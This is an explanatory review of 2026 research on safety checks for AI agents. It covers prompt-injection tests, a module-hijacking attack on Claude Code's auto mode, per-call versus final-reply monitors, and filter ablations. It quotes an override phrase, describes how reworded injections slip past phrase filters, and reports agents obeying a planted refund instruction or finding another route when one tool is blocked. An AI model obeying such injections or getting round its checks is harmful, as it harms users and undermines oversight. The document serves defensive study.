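Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response to Apollo's findings and reports that its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those rates cover both attacks Anthropic had seen and attacks Apollo had withheld. The classifier also improved on the withheld attacks alone, where it caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

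Most of it came from giving the classifier more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work itself before running a command that could destroy it, and passes the result to the classifier. This partly makes up for the missing tool results without relying on the agent's account.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) leaves open whether a check should step in when an agent writes a risky change or later, when the agent runs or publishes it. An early check blocks some changes that would never have done harm, but a late check has only a few chances to catch harmful ones.

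Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also commissioned, tested prompt injection in 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But the same models with no permission checks had an average attack success rate of only 0.09%, or about two successes if each of the three faced 720 attempts. Because the models resisted nearly every attack even without those checks, the result shows very little about what auto mode added.

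The test provides better evidence about a competitor's checks. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the programming agent Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review on, so the review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The comparison between the companies is less reliable, because Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its review before Anthropic published the results. For Opus 5 in a browser, The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios, but only with auto mode on, so the checks may matter more there.

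In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that people tire of approving commands, but asked for more independent tests of prompt injection. He doubted that auto mode could stop a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing the code. Less than three weeks later, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) described a related attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who put its success rate at 80%. In the attack, Claude Code unpacks an archive and runs code that loads a standard Python module. That module tries to load a second one, but Python loads the attacker's file of the same name from the archive instead. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful code.

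The classifier was in the right place, just before the command ran, but the text of the command did not show what it would do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness with 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and the same command. Six existing systems, including auto mode, allowed the harm in 35.3 to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a GLM model as the agent, so the result is not a miss rate for Anthropic's usual set-up.

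The paper's own system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows a model what changed. If the model objects, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks. This works well for file changes, which software can undo, but not for a £900 refund, because restoring the workspace would not bring the money back. Caper therefore keeps the network off during the trial, so the model can see that a program tried to contact the payment system but not what the payment would have done.

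## Checking every tool call or only the final reply

Caper can restore a deleted file but cannot reverse a payment, so some actions need a check before they happen. Checking every action takes time, though. AgentDoG 1.5, a 2026 checking model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, runs only once, just before the agent's final reply. GuardianAgentBench, a benchmark from the same year led by the software company Vectara, includes a check that runs before each tool call. Both projects tested single agents, but a builder faces the same choice for each tool-using agent in a chain.

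### One check before the reply

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDoG 1.5*, attached their check to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine. It works as follows:

1. While the agent works, a proxy copies the user's messages, the tool calls and the tool results into a record.
2. When the agent has drafted its final reply, the system holds the draft back.
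3. AgentDoG 1.5 reads the draft together with the record, then writes an analysis and a verdict.
4. The system delivers a safe reply and blocks an unsafe one. Operators can look up the reasons on a dashboard.

Liu and colleagues give three reasons for checking once, just before the final reply. Long tasks can involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls, and checking each one would add a noticeable delay. Frameworks also differ in the hooks they offer around tool calls, whereas the popular ones all allow a check just before the reply. A judge with the whole record can also recognise a pattern that no single call reveals.

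The experiment used OpenClaw running on the model GLM-5.1, with cases from three benchmarks. It compared two sizes of AgentDoG 1.5 (0.8 and 4 billion parameters) with two older guard models in the same position. The table shows how many unsafe replies reached the user. The last row is an estimate based on the published averages for time to the first token, time for each later token and verdict length.

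| Cases | No check | Qwen3Guard 4B | Llama Guard 3 8B | AgentDoG 1.5 0.8B | AgentDoG 1.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety, finance (16) | 9 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| AgentHazard, theft of hidden prompts (260) | 109 | 109 | 109 | 76 | 70 |
| CIK-Bench, selected cases (35) | 33 | 32 | 14 | 30 | 15 |
| Seconds per verdict | – | 0.2–0.3 | 0.1 | 5–6 | 8–11 |

Across all 311 cases, the larger version of AgentDoG reduced unsafe replies by 42%, from 151 to 88. Most of the evidence comes from the prompt-theft cases, where the two older models stopped no thefts. On CIK-Bench, Llama Guard did as well as the larger AgentDoG in much less time.

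Liu and colleagues call the delay practical because the first token of a verdict arrives in under a second. But the system can't release the reply until the verdict is complete, and AgentDoG 1.5 writes several hundred tokens. For the larger version on the prompt thefts:

0.296 + 493 × 0.0207 ≈ 10.5 seconds

That supports their argument against checking every call, at least with this model. Fifty such verdicts in a row would take almost nine minutes, compared with about seven seconds for Llama Guard.

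The results also don't show how often AgentDoG 1.5 would block a good reply, since all three sets consist of harmful scenarios. In an independent comparison by Kachuee and colleagues, AgentDoG 1.5 lowered attack success from 27.1% to 19.1%, and ToolSafe, a guard for tool calls, lowered it to 10.6%. Both reduced the agents' performance on harmless tasks.

### A check before every call

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, built their check into the LlamaIndex framework. Whenever the agent proposes one or more tool calls, three tests run at the same time. The first checks whether the arguments are valid, the second whether the agent has skipped a tool it needed, and the third whether the call is irrelevant or redundant. Each test receives the conversation so far, the available tools and the proposed calls. If all three pass, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the agent gets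 written feedback, such as a note that a user's ID is missing, and can revise its plan and try again. After two failed retries, the system permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the feedback.

The benchmark has 580 scenarios in six areas, including customer service, email and finance. In 182 of them, something goes wrong with the tools, such as an error, incomplete data or a planted instruction. A run passes only if the agent answers correctly and makes the expected tool calls. The scores therefore measure whether agents do their work properly, and the benchmark doesn't separately report how often harm was prevented.

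The check improved all six models tested, by between 2.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro and 7.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Safety instructions in the system prompt did less for every model and slightly lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's score. For Claude Opus 4.5, Naik and colleagues also compared individual scenarios:

| Result without the check | Scenarios | Changed with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 151 | 30 now passed (19.9%) |
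| Passed | 429 | 2 now failed (0.5%) |

Some of the 30 might have passed on a second attempt anyway. But only two of the earlier passes turned into failures, and there should have been more if chance played a large part. A more serious concern is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped create the scenarios, performed all three tests and graded the results, so the check may partly have steered agents towards what it would grade highly. However, the grader agreed with human reviewers on 56 of 60 sampled cases.

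Four out of five failures remained, and the position of the check may explain some of them. Almost half of Opus 4.5's failures in LlamaIndex were missing tool calls. The test for skipped tools runs only when the agent proposes a call, so it doesn't run when the agent skips the last call and answers. A check before the reply could detect that omission.

Naik and colleagues' results include no figures for added time or cost. The average scenario needs about two rounds of tool calls, which means about six extra model calls before any retries. The three tests in each round run at the same time, so they add less delay than they would if run one after another. But a task with 50 rounds would need 150 extra model calls, and no scenario in the benchmark is close to that long.

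### A secret in a draft and a payment already sent

A support agent might read a settings file while looking into a fault, then include an access key from the file in its draft answer. Nobody outside the company has received the key yet, so a check before the reply is sent can still stop the leak. The record of earlier steps makes the key easier to identify, because a random-looking string in a draft could be an order number, but the earlier tool result shows that it came from a settings file.

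In the kettle case, the £900 has already been sent, so blocking the apology only leaves the customer without an answer. The check can then help only by alerting staff, who may be able to recall the transfer.

Liu and colleagues tested only attacks whose harm a check on the final reply could still prevent, so the 42% reduction applies only to harms of that kind. One source of cases was CIK-Bench, introduced in *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which runs 88 cases per model on a live OpenClaw assistant connected to real email and payment services. In that benchmark, a refund counts as harm only when the payment service confirms it. Liu and colleagues kept 35 cases that they could judge from the final reply, because many of the original attacks do their damage earlier. From AgentHazard, they used one of ten risk categories, the theft of hidden prompts, where the harm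 occurs in the reply.

Even in the finance cases, it is unclear whether blocking the final reply prevents harm. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful when the agent completes the harmful action, such as putting the attacker's details in a draft email or overwriting a trusted configuration file. Liu and colleagues instead count a run as unsafe when the final reply indicates that a harmful financial action is complete. Blocking the reply prevents harm if the reply contains the draft email. If the agent has already changed the file, blocking the reply improves the score but leaves the change in place.

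Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that a check before the action can prevent such harm. They gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 a checklist to go through before acting, which included whether the action could be undone. Attacks through the agent's stored memory then succeeded 17.5% of the time, down from 89.2%. The success rate of attacks through newly installed skills fell only from 88.5% to 63.8%, because a skill can contain code that runs without the model reading it. These results suggest that the moment before an action is a good time to intervene, although the agent went through the checklist itself, so this was not a test of an independent check.

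Liu and colleagues accept that their check can't undo earlier effects, and they recommend combining it with selective checks on tool calls, limits on permissions and human approval for high-risk actions. Their argument about overhead therefore counts against checking every call, and builders can avoid most of that overhead if they sort tools by how hard their effects are to undo. Looking up an order changes nothing. Software can reverse a file edit if it has kept a copy of the original, so that check can wait until somebody is about to rely on the file. Making a payment, sending an email or deleting something without a backup needs a check beforehand. If three of 50 calls need one, checking only those three with the larger AgentDoG would add about half a minute, compared with almost nine minutes for all 50.

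Tool calls must be sorted carefully because a tool that seems only to read can also send data. A web request, for instance, can leak a secret in its URL. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, lets the agent read files without its classifier's approval but requires that approval for web requests.

### Harm spread over harmless-looking steps

Suppose the refund agent pays £40 back to the customer's own card three times. Each payment obeys the shop's rules on amount and card. Only the history shows that the shop has refunded one kettle three times. The shop can prevent this by limiting the total refunded per order, but it can write such rules only for patterns it has thought of. For other patterns, it needs a whole-run check.

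Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi measured how much that helps in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026). They used 582 harmful tasks that a user had split into innocent-looking requests, and 583 harmless tasks of similar form. They also tested prompt injection, where in the harmless runs the agent read a planted instruction but ignored it. The table shows three monitors, all running on the model Gemma 4 and allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless runs.

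| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Divided tasks caught | First flag at the right time | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The action in it | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| The whole run so far | The purpose of the tasks together | 96% | 17% | No usable setting |
| The whole run so far | The agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% |

Reading the whole run reduced the share of missed tasks from 22% to about 5%. The single-message monitor still did better than one might expect, probably because most of these tasks eventually require an action that looks harmful by itself, even though dividing a task makes its early steps look innocent.

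The monitors' results depended as much on what they judged as on how much they read. The second monitor could not distinguish an agent that obeyed a planted instruction from one that ignored it, and even at its strictest setting it flagged 63% of the harmless runs. The third monitor read the same text but judged only what the agent did, and it caught nearly every injection.

A flag counted as timely if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the tool call that achieved the goal. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often at a preparatory step that did no harm. An early flag still prevents the damage, but it also stops agents that might have gone no further. When Pramod and colleagues had the agent refuse at the first harmful step, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these runs with most models. The timing figures somewhat overstate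 how well the monitors did, because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results.

All three monitors ran while the agents were working. Before every tool call, a check can use the record up to that point, and GuardianAgentBench's tests receive it. Liu and colleagues count access to the whole record as an advantage of checking late, but a late check adds only the last few entries, which matter for detecting omissions and checking the text of the reply.

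A longer record doesn't help much if the model can't interpret it. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, gave four guard models the written steps of 2,653 harmful tasks. The models flagged 1 to 4% of the first steps on their own and only 15 to 27% of the tasks when all the steps were joined. The models judged only the instructions, not what an agent did with them, which may have made the harm harder to detect.

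Pramod and colleagues' experiment is also limited because one model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools, and because the main results don't cover attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### Tracing a call back to its evidence

A per-call check with access to the history still needs a question to ask. Asking a model whether an action seems right gives inconsistent answers. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, propose asking whether the call can be traced to evidence in the agent's context, meaning the user's request, the tools' documentation and the results of earlier calls. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, skips tools that only read and puts every other proposed call through three stages:

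1. **Tool.** Does the chosen tool serve a step towards what the user asked for? If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money fails.
2. **Arguments.** Can each value be derived from the request or from an earlier result? An amount of $300 fails if the only evidence is for $30. A value doesn't have to appear word for word, so $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850.
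3. **Interpretation.** Is this the only action that the evidence supports? If the user said only to "handle" a payment request, paying and declining are both possible, so the agent has to ask. The model performing this stage isn't told which action the agent proposed, so it can't simply find reasons to agree.

A call that fails any stage does not run. In the notation of the paper, the condition on arguments is that for every pair (p, v) of a parameter and its value, there is some evidence e in the request q or the history h from which v can be derived:

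∀(p, v) ∈ a : ∃e ∈ E(q, h) such that v derives from e

The condition leaves out free text such as the body of an email, which an agent is supposed to compose. An agent could therefore email a harmful message to a well-supported address.

She and colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard on recorded runs from two benchmarks and compared it with a model asked only whether each action was aligned. The error rates are averaged over 11 models and the costs over four.

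| Measure | Direct question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench (148) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Wrong runs missed, WorkBench (62) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Correct runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench (34) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench (326) | 31.2% | 13.0% |
| Cost per run | $0.003 | $0.011 |

The largest improvement came on the Agent-SafetyBench runs, which the researchers selected because the requests lacked necessary information, the problem the third stage addresses. On WorkBench, where the mistakes were more varied, the system missed almost one in five. It also interrupted about one in eight successful runs there, though some of those interruptions may have been reasonable, because WorkBench doesn't treat a vague request as a reason to stop.

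ProvenanceGuard took 2.9 seconds on average to check a run when using a fast commercial model, and 7.5 seconds when using a small model on a local machine. These runs had only about two steps each. ProvenanceGuard also relies on the agent's own plan to tell what each call is for, so a call that fits a bad plan can pass.

### When a summary replaces the record

A trace shows where a value came from, but not whether that source was authorised to supply it. If a single agent handled the kettle refund, the £900 and the account ending in 7719 would both trace back to an earlier tool result, because the courier's note is part of the order record, so the second stage would pass them. The third stage might still flag the refund, since the same record supports a £40 refund to the customer's card. She and colleagues designed the system to catch honest mistakes and did not test it against planted instructions.

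The three-agent shop lacks even that safeguard, because the refund agent never receives the order record. It receives only the orchestrator's message, which gives an amount and an account. If the check treats this message as the user's request, the message fully supports both values and the check sees no alternatives. If the check accepts only the customer's own words and the refund agent's own tool results, it blocks both the £900 refund and a legitimate £40 one, because neither source contains the price.

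The summary also turns the demand into a plain statement, in this case the order agent's report of a £900 refund. Wei and colleagues compared three planted web texts with the same layout and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 verified a command against other sources but accepted a plain statement. In experiments with several agents, Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, found that provenance tracing fails once the visible link to the source is gone, and that checks on single messages miss harm that appears only when the parts are joined.

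A builder can keep every important value linked to its source by having each message name the record and field the value came from. The check on the payment tool can then open the order record and find that the £900 comes from a delivery note, while the price field contains £40. Only the check needs to read the record. Forwarding the whole record to the refund agent would also preserve the evidence, but it would spread the customer's private data in the way AgentLeak measured.

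## ChannelGuard: the same filter at six points

AgentDoG 1.5 and GuardianAgentBench use different judges, which look for different faults in different agents. Comparing their results therefore can't show how much the position of a check matters by itself. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *CHANNELGUARD*, came closer to isolating it. They put one simple filter at each point where text passes from one part of a chain to the next, then removed the filters one at a time. (MAS-Guard, by Kachuee and colleagues, also removes layers, but its layers are different kinds of check.)

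### The chain and the filter's rule

The chain answers general-knowledge questions that require combining several facts. A planner splits the question into subtasks for three workers, which run in parallel. Each worker can call a tool and read a shared memory. A verifier then scores each worker's answer for safety five times, and a synthesiser combines the answers that pass into one reply. Most runs used OpenAI's GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which applies its own content filter to requests. Hossain and colleagues repeated some of the tests on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

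The filter splits a text into sentences. A small model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter then compares every sentence with 20 known attack phrases, such as "Ignore all previous instructions and do the following instead." It measures the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The highest match becomes the risk score of the whole text:

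risk(t) = max cos(e(s), e(b)), over all sentences s in the text t and all phrases b on the list

The score determines what happens next:

- At 0.60 or above, the filter blocks the text and passes on an empty one.
- From 0.42 up to 0.60, it shortens the text to its first two sentences.
- Below 0.42, it passes the text unchanged.

The filter uses the highest match rather than the average, so an attacker can't hide one hostile sentence in a long harmless passage. The filter takes about five milliseconds and doesn't call a large language model.

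Shortening works only if the hostile part starts in the third sentence or later. At the entry, users often put it first, and attacks succeeded in 58 of the 248 runs in which the filter had shortened the request. The later filters had no such failures. However, none of the attacks through tools or memory succeeded on GPT-5 even with every filter off, so shortening may have done little to prevent them. The courier's planted note in the kettle example could easily fit into two sentences, and shortening would then leave it whole.

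### Where the filters sit

The table lists the filters in the order in which text reaches them, with the number of blocks in the main test on GPT-5.

| Text the filter receives | Kind of check | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The user's question | Entry | 21 |
| A subtask from the planner to a worker | Outbound message | 4 |
| A tool's result | Tool result | 90 |
| An entry from the shared memory | Tool result | Not listed |
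| A worker's answer | Return message | 1 |
| A worker's answer, just before the verifier | Return message | 0 |
| All surviving answers, before the synthesiser | Return message | 0 |

The 90 blocks on tool results correspond to 30 attacked runs with three workers each. Hossain and colleagues refer to six filters but list seven, and their pseudocode runs only one of the two filters on a worker's answer.

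ChannelGuard has no filter on proposed tool calls or on the synthesiser's final reply, so the experiment doesn't test two of the places that matter most in the shop. The verifier doesn't cover them either, because it judges only the workers' answers. It also lets through answers that it rates safe on average but with widely varying scores. About one in five of these came from runs in which the attack succeeded.

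### Removing one filter at a time

For the removal test, the researchers used one attack, a prompt injection in the user's question meant to make the system print a marker word. The attack succeeds if the word appears in the final reply. They ran it on GPT-5, with 30 questions per configuration.

| Filter removed | Attacks that succeeded | ChannelGuard blocked | Azure blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 17 | 6 |
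| Entry | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Subtask | 1 | 18 | 8 |
| Tool result | 1 | 17 | 8 |
| Worker's answer | 3 | 18 | 7 |
| Worker's answer, just before the verifier | 1 | 17 | 7 |
| All answers, before the synthesiser | 4 | 17 | 8 |

ChannelGuard blocked 17 or 18 attacks whenever the entry filter was in place and none without it, whereas removing any other filter tested hardly changed the number. The other filters may still be useful against different attacks. In this test, the attack arrives in the user's question, which the entry filter receives word for word. The tool-result filter receives only harmless results from an unpoisoned tool, so removing that filter can't make a difference. Hossain and colleagues put no other attack through the removal test, and they never removed the memory filter.

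Removing one filter at a time also hides overlap. If two filters would each stop the same attack, removing either one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. The run without the entry filter is more informative here, because attacks that filter would have stopped can reach the later ones. In that run, the later filters blocked none of the 30 attacks. Azure's filter stopped ten, the verifier flagged three, and four succeeded.

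Some of the later filters could have caught something, since the attack's effects pass through the planner's subtasks and the workers' answers. But by then a model has processed the text, so the same filter is checking different evidence of the attack. A worker that obeys the attack may produce only the marker word, which doesn't look much like a command to ignore previous instructions. A check on a worker's answer needs to look for the result of an attack, such as an unrequested payment or a reply that doesn't address the question.

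The differences in successful attacks are too small to rank the filters. Without the last filter, the one before the synthesiser, four attacks succeeded (13%) instead of two (7%). Hossain and colleagues call that filter essential, but it blocked nothing in the main test. It could have helped by shortening a text, though chance is a simpler explanation.

The paper also gives different results for what should be the same configuration. With all filters on, the attack succeeded against GPT-5 five times out of 30 in the main test, twice in the removal test and three times in two further tests. Hossain and colleagues attribute such differences to randomness in GPT-5 and Azure's filter, and expect results to vary by about one run in 30. That randomness can't explain why the entry filter blocked 21 requests in the main test and 17 in the removal test, because the entry filter's decisions aren't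 random and the questions were the same. Something else in the set-up must have changed. All the runs also used a single random seed, which fixes the choice of questions.

A better removal test would use a separate attack for each place and a model vulnerable to those attacks. It would run each attack with no filters, with one filter at a time, and with all filters but one.

### Blocked attacks and prevented attacks

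The most impressive result in the paper concerns poisoned tool results. The filter at that point blocked 30 of 30 attacks on each of three models, GPT-5 and the two Claude models. But with ChannelGuard switched off, none of those 90 attacks succeeded either, because the models or Azure's filter stopped them all. Blocking an attack is different from preventing one that would have succeeded:

prevented = successes without the filter − successes with the filter

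For tool results, that gives no attacks prevented out of 90 blocked. For the entry filter, the removal test gives 4 − 2, or two attacks prevented in 30 runs, which may be chance. A builder who compared only the numbers of blocks would rank the tool-result filter first, although it wasn't needed to stop any of these attacks.

The filter scores the tool's text without using the agent's model, so it gives the same result on the same text whichever model comes next. The three perfect scores are therefore not independent confirmations. The tool was also a mock-up that returned prepared facts with an injection added at the end. A live web search would return more varied text, and attackers who write their own pages would vary it further.

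Blocking can save work even when it doesn't prevent any successful attacks. Thirty runs with an injection in the question took 2,621 seconds without filters and 794 seconds with them, mainly because the entry filter ended most runs before any expensive model started. On poisoned tool results, the saving was only about 15%, because the planner had already run. A redundant filter is also a backup if the builder later switches to a weaker model.

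Other data show that blocking more attacks doesn't always prevent more harm. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) analysed 461,640 attempts to attack an email assistant in a public challenge. The assistant's defences detected 49.7% of the attempts. Another 46.8% got past the defences but never led to a tool call, and only 0.72% achieved everything the attacker wanted. A better filter that also caught the 46.8% would have almost doubled the number of blocked attacks without preventing any harmful actions.

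Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, measured something closer to prevention by recording all traffic between agents and their models. Han sent 900 attacks from one agent to another, using three agent programs and five models, and sorted the outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model started, then stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
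| The model complied, but the agent software blocked the action | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The software's blocks are counted here only when the model had already complied, so its 82 blocks are stronger evidence than ChannelGuard's 90. The software stopped about a quarter of the 325 attacks that the models carried out in full. It didn't stop more partly because a blocked model often tried another way to get the same result, such as writing through the terminal after a file tool was blocked.

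This method suits a check on actions, which runs after the model has chosen what to do. If a filter removes text before the model reads it, there is no record of what the model would have done, and the only way to find out is to rerun the attack with the filter off.

### Tracing what stopped an attack

Hossain and colleagues recorded which layer, if any, stopped the attack in each run. They assigned each run to the first category that applied, in this order: the attack succeeded, a ChannelGuard filter blocked it, the provider's filter blocked it, the verifier rated an answer unsafe, the synthesiser refused, or the system answered safely without any of these. The table shows four attacks on GPT-5, with 30 runs per row.

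| Attack | ChannelGuard filters | Succeeded | ChannelGuard blocked | Azure blocked | Verifier or synthesiser | Answered safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in the question | Off | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Injection in the question | On | 5 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Poisoned tool result | Off | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 6 |
| Poisoned tool result | On | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blunt commands in memory | Off | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
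| Blunt commands in memory | On | 0 | 2 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| Invented user consent in memory | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| Invented user consent in memory | On | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

An ordinary report of attack success rates would show zero for the last three attacks, with or without ChannelGuard. The tracing shows that without ChannelGuard, Azure's filter stopped 54 of the 60 attacks through tool results and blunt commands in memory. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with the two Claude models, which had no comparable outside filter, the success rate stayed at zero, but only the model itself was stopping the attacks.

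The method identifies which layer acted, but not whether that layer was necessary. It credits ChannelGuard for all 30 poisoned tool results, although the same attacks failed without it. The order of the categories also slightly favours ChannelGuard, because a run in which both its filter and Azure's acted counts as ChannelGuard's.

Even the clearest improvement in the table could be due to chance. The filters reduced the number of successful injections placed in the question from ten to five. On the same set of questions, six attacks succeeded only without the filters and one succeeded only with them. If the filters had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight.

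### Owned and borrowed protection

Hossain and colleagues use this tracing to distinguish protection that the application owns from protection that it borrows from a model or a cloud provider. The builder can inspect and test an owned filter and keep it when changing models. Borrowed protection may disappear if the builder switches providers or the provider revises its policy, and the builder can't tell from a success rate of zero that this could happen.

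Borrowing is risky because models differ so much. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5. The removal test shows an example of borrowing. When the researchers removed the entry filter, Azure's filter stopped ten attacks instead of six. With a provider that had no such filter, the model would have had to resist those ten attacks itself.

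But a filter the builder owns isn't necessarily a good one. Against blunt commands in memory, Azure's filter did most of the blocking even with ChannelGuard on. A provider can also improve its filter as new attacks appear, while somebody has to update a list of 20 phrases. Hossain and colleagues recommend using both, which is sensible as long as the builder also tests the application without the provider's filter, for example on another model.

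The builder can also influence how well a borrowed model resists, because the application writes the labels on messages from other agents. In Han's experiment, the same five models refused 69% of attacks in the agent program Hermes but only 35% in OpenClaw. Han found that Hermes put a warning in front of these messages that the sender was untrusted, while OpenClaw's label gave only the message's source. In one combination of attack and model, replacing the Hermes warning with neutral wording raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 60% in 20 runs.

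### Different filters in the same place

ChannelGuard did worst against attackers who knew its phrase list and reworded their injections to avoid it. On GPT-5, these attacks succeeded in 20 of 30 runs with the filters on and the same number with them off. The injections still arrived in the user's question, so the entry filter was in the right place to catch them, but the new wording didn't match its phrases.

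*AttriGuard* (2026) explains why such filters are brittle. They test whether a text resembles an instruction or a known attack, so attackers can get past them by presenting the same demand as a step in a normal workflow or as ordinary data, as the courier's note does.

Hossain and colleagues also tested other defences that work only at the entry. Here the position stays the same and the filter changes, the reverse of the removal test. The table shows successful attacks out of 30 on GPT-5.

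| Defence | Position | Plain injection | Reworded injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 20 |
| ChannelGuard | All its points | 5 | 20 |
| IBProtector, a similar phrase filter | Entry | 1 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge | Entry | 0 | 13 |
| SmoothLLM | Entry | 2 | 6 |

SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of the request and follows the majority result, so it has no fixed list for an attacker to avoid. It reduced the number of successful reworded attacks from 20 to six, a much larger reduction than either phrase filter achieved. But the attackers had tailored their wording to ChannelGuard's list, and might have done better against SmoothLLM if they had prepared for it.

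The single phrase filter at the entry did at least as well as ChannelGuard against plain injections. With so few runs, the gap between one success and five may be due to chance, and ChannelGuard had only two successes in the removal test. But I found no sign that repeating the filter at later points helped against an attack that came in with the question. Later filters matter for attacks that enter later. IBProtector blocked none of the poisoned tool results because it never received them.

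In another comparison at a fixed position, the shared memory, ChannelGuard blocked 20 of 30 attacks that invented an earlier consent by the user. It blocked none of the 30 that began as a harmless conversation and drifted into a command, and none of the 30 that used forged labels for system messages. All of these attacks failed on GPT-5 anyway, so the misses did no harm, but they would matter on a model more likely to act on what is in its memory.

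A longer phrase list didn't help. The filters blocked 17 plain injections whether the list had 5, 20 or 50 phrases, and successful attacks rose from two to three to five, a difference that may be chance. Only eight of the 20 standard phrases were ever the best match for a blocked text. Three phrases on the list contain the test's marker word, and these accounted for just over half of the recorded blocks. That could have made the filter look better than it is, so the researchers repeated three of the attacks with random markers. Blocks fell from 32 to 28, which suggests that the filter mostly recognises the surrounding commands.

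The late filters also did poorly by another measure. Hossain and colleagues calculated how often each filter gave an attacked run a higher risk score than a harmless one, where guessing would score 50%. The filters on subtasks and answers scored 39 to 43%. The test covered only attacks through tools and memory, so it is weak evidence about other attacks. The entry filter scored 83%, which is odd because these attacks should have left the user's question unchanged.

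Lowering the threshold can make any of these filters stricter. At 0.15, ChannelGuard blocked all 30 plain injections, but the researchers didn't test that setting on harmless questions. At the normal setting, its filters blocked none of 30 harmless questions, though with such a small sample the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 10%. The system answered 16 of those questions correctly, compared with 17 without filters.

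General-knowledge questions are also an easy test because they rarely contain anything that resembles a command, whereas customer emails and delivery notes often do. Hashmi and colleagues trained a detector on two collections of attacks, and it wrongly flagged 65.2% of harmless texts containing words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". After they added harmless texts of this kind to the training data, the rate fell to 0.6%. A shop that wants to filter delivery notes would need similar examples from its own records, including the courier's "leave with the neighbour".

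## MAS-Guard: checks inside each agent compared with checks on messages

Kachuee and colleagues at Oracle built MAS-Guard, which has one layer of checks inside each agent and another on the messages that enter or leave it. Their removal test was much broader than ChannelGuard's. It covered 6,615 attack cases from six benchmarks, including many in which the attacker controls an agent or alters a message. Averaged over all the cases, the checks inside agents appear far more useful, but the checks on messages did better in the benchmarks with several agents.

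### The two layers

Inside an agent, MAS-Guard runs three checks, each of which is a prompt for the model Gemma 4 26B.

| Check | What it looks for | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A user message that tries to override the agent's instructions or safeguards | Block |
| Tool result | Returned content that gives the agent orders | Block |
| Tool call | An action that doesn't serve the user's task (tools marked as read-only are exempt) | Ask for confirmation |

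Kachuee and colleagues had an AI agent refine these prompts on 2,200 examples from five other benchmarks, with a 1% limit on false positives. All three prompts include an instruction to allow unclear cases.

The tool-call check tests whether the kind of action fits the task, not whether the arguments are correct or company policy permits them. The customer with the missing kettle asked about a refund, so this check could easily pass the £900 payment.

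The message layer relies on a role that the developer writes for each agent, which Kachuee and colleagues call a charter. The charter describes the agent's job, the message formats it may send and receive, the topics its messages must avoid, and the capabilities it may use. A separate configuration lists which agents may contact each other. Ordinary software enforces the routes, formats and capabilities, and a model checks the topics. A message between two agents must comply with both agents' charters.

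For example, the shop could define the order agent's role as reporting order numbers and delivery statuses, and never requesting payments or supplying account numbers. The agent's report that £900 is due to account 7719 would then violate that role. A role check only needs to recognise that this agent has no reason to send the message, whereas a filter for attack language needs to recognise an attack.

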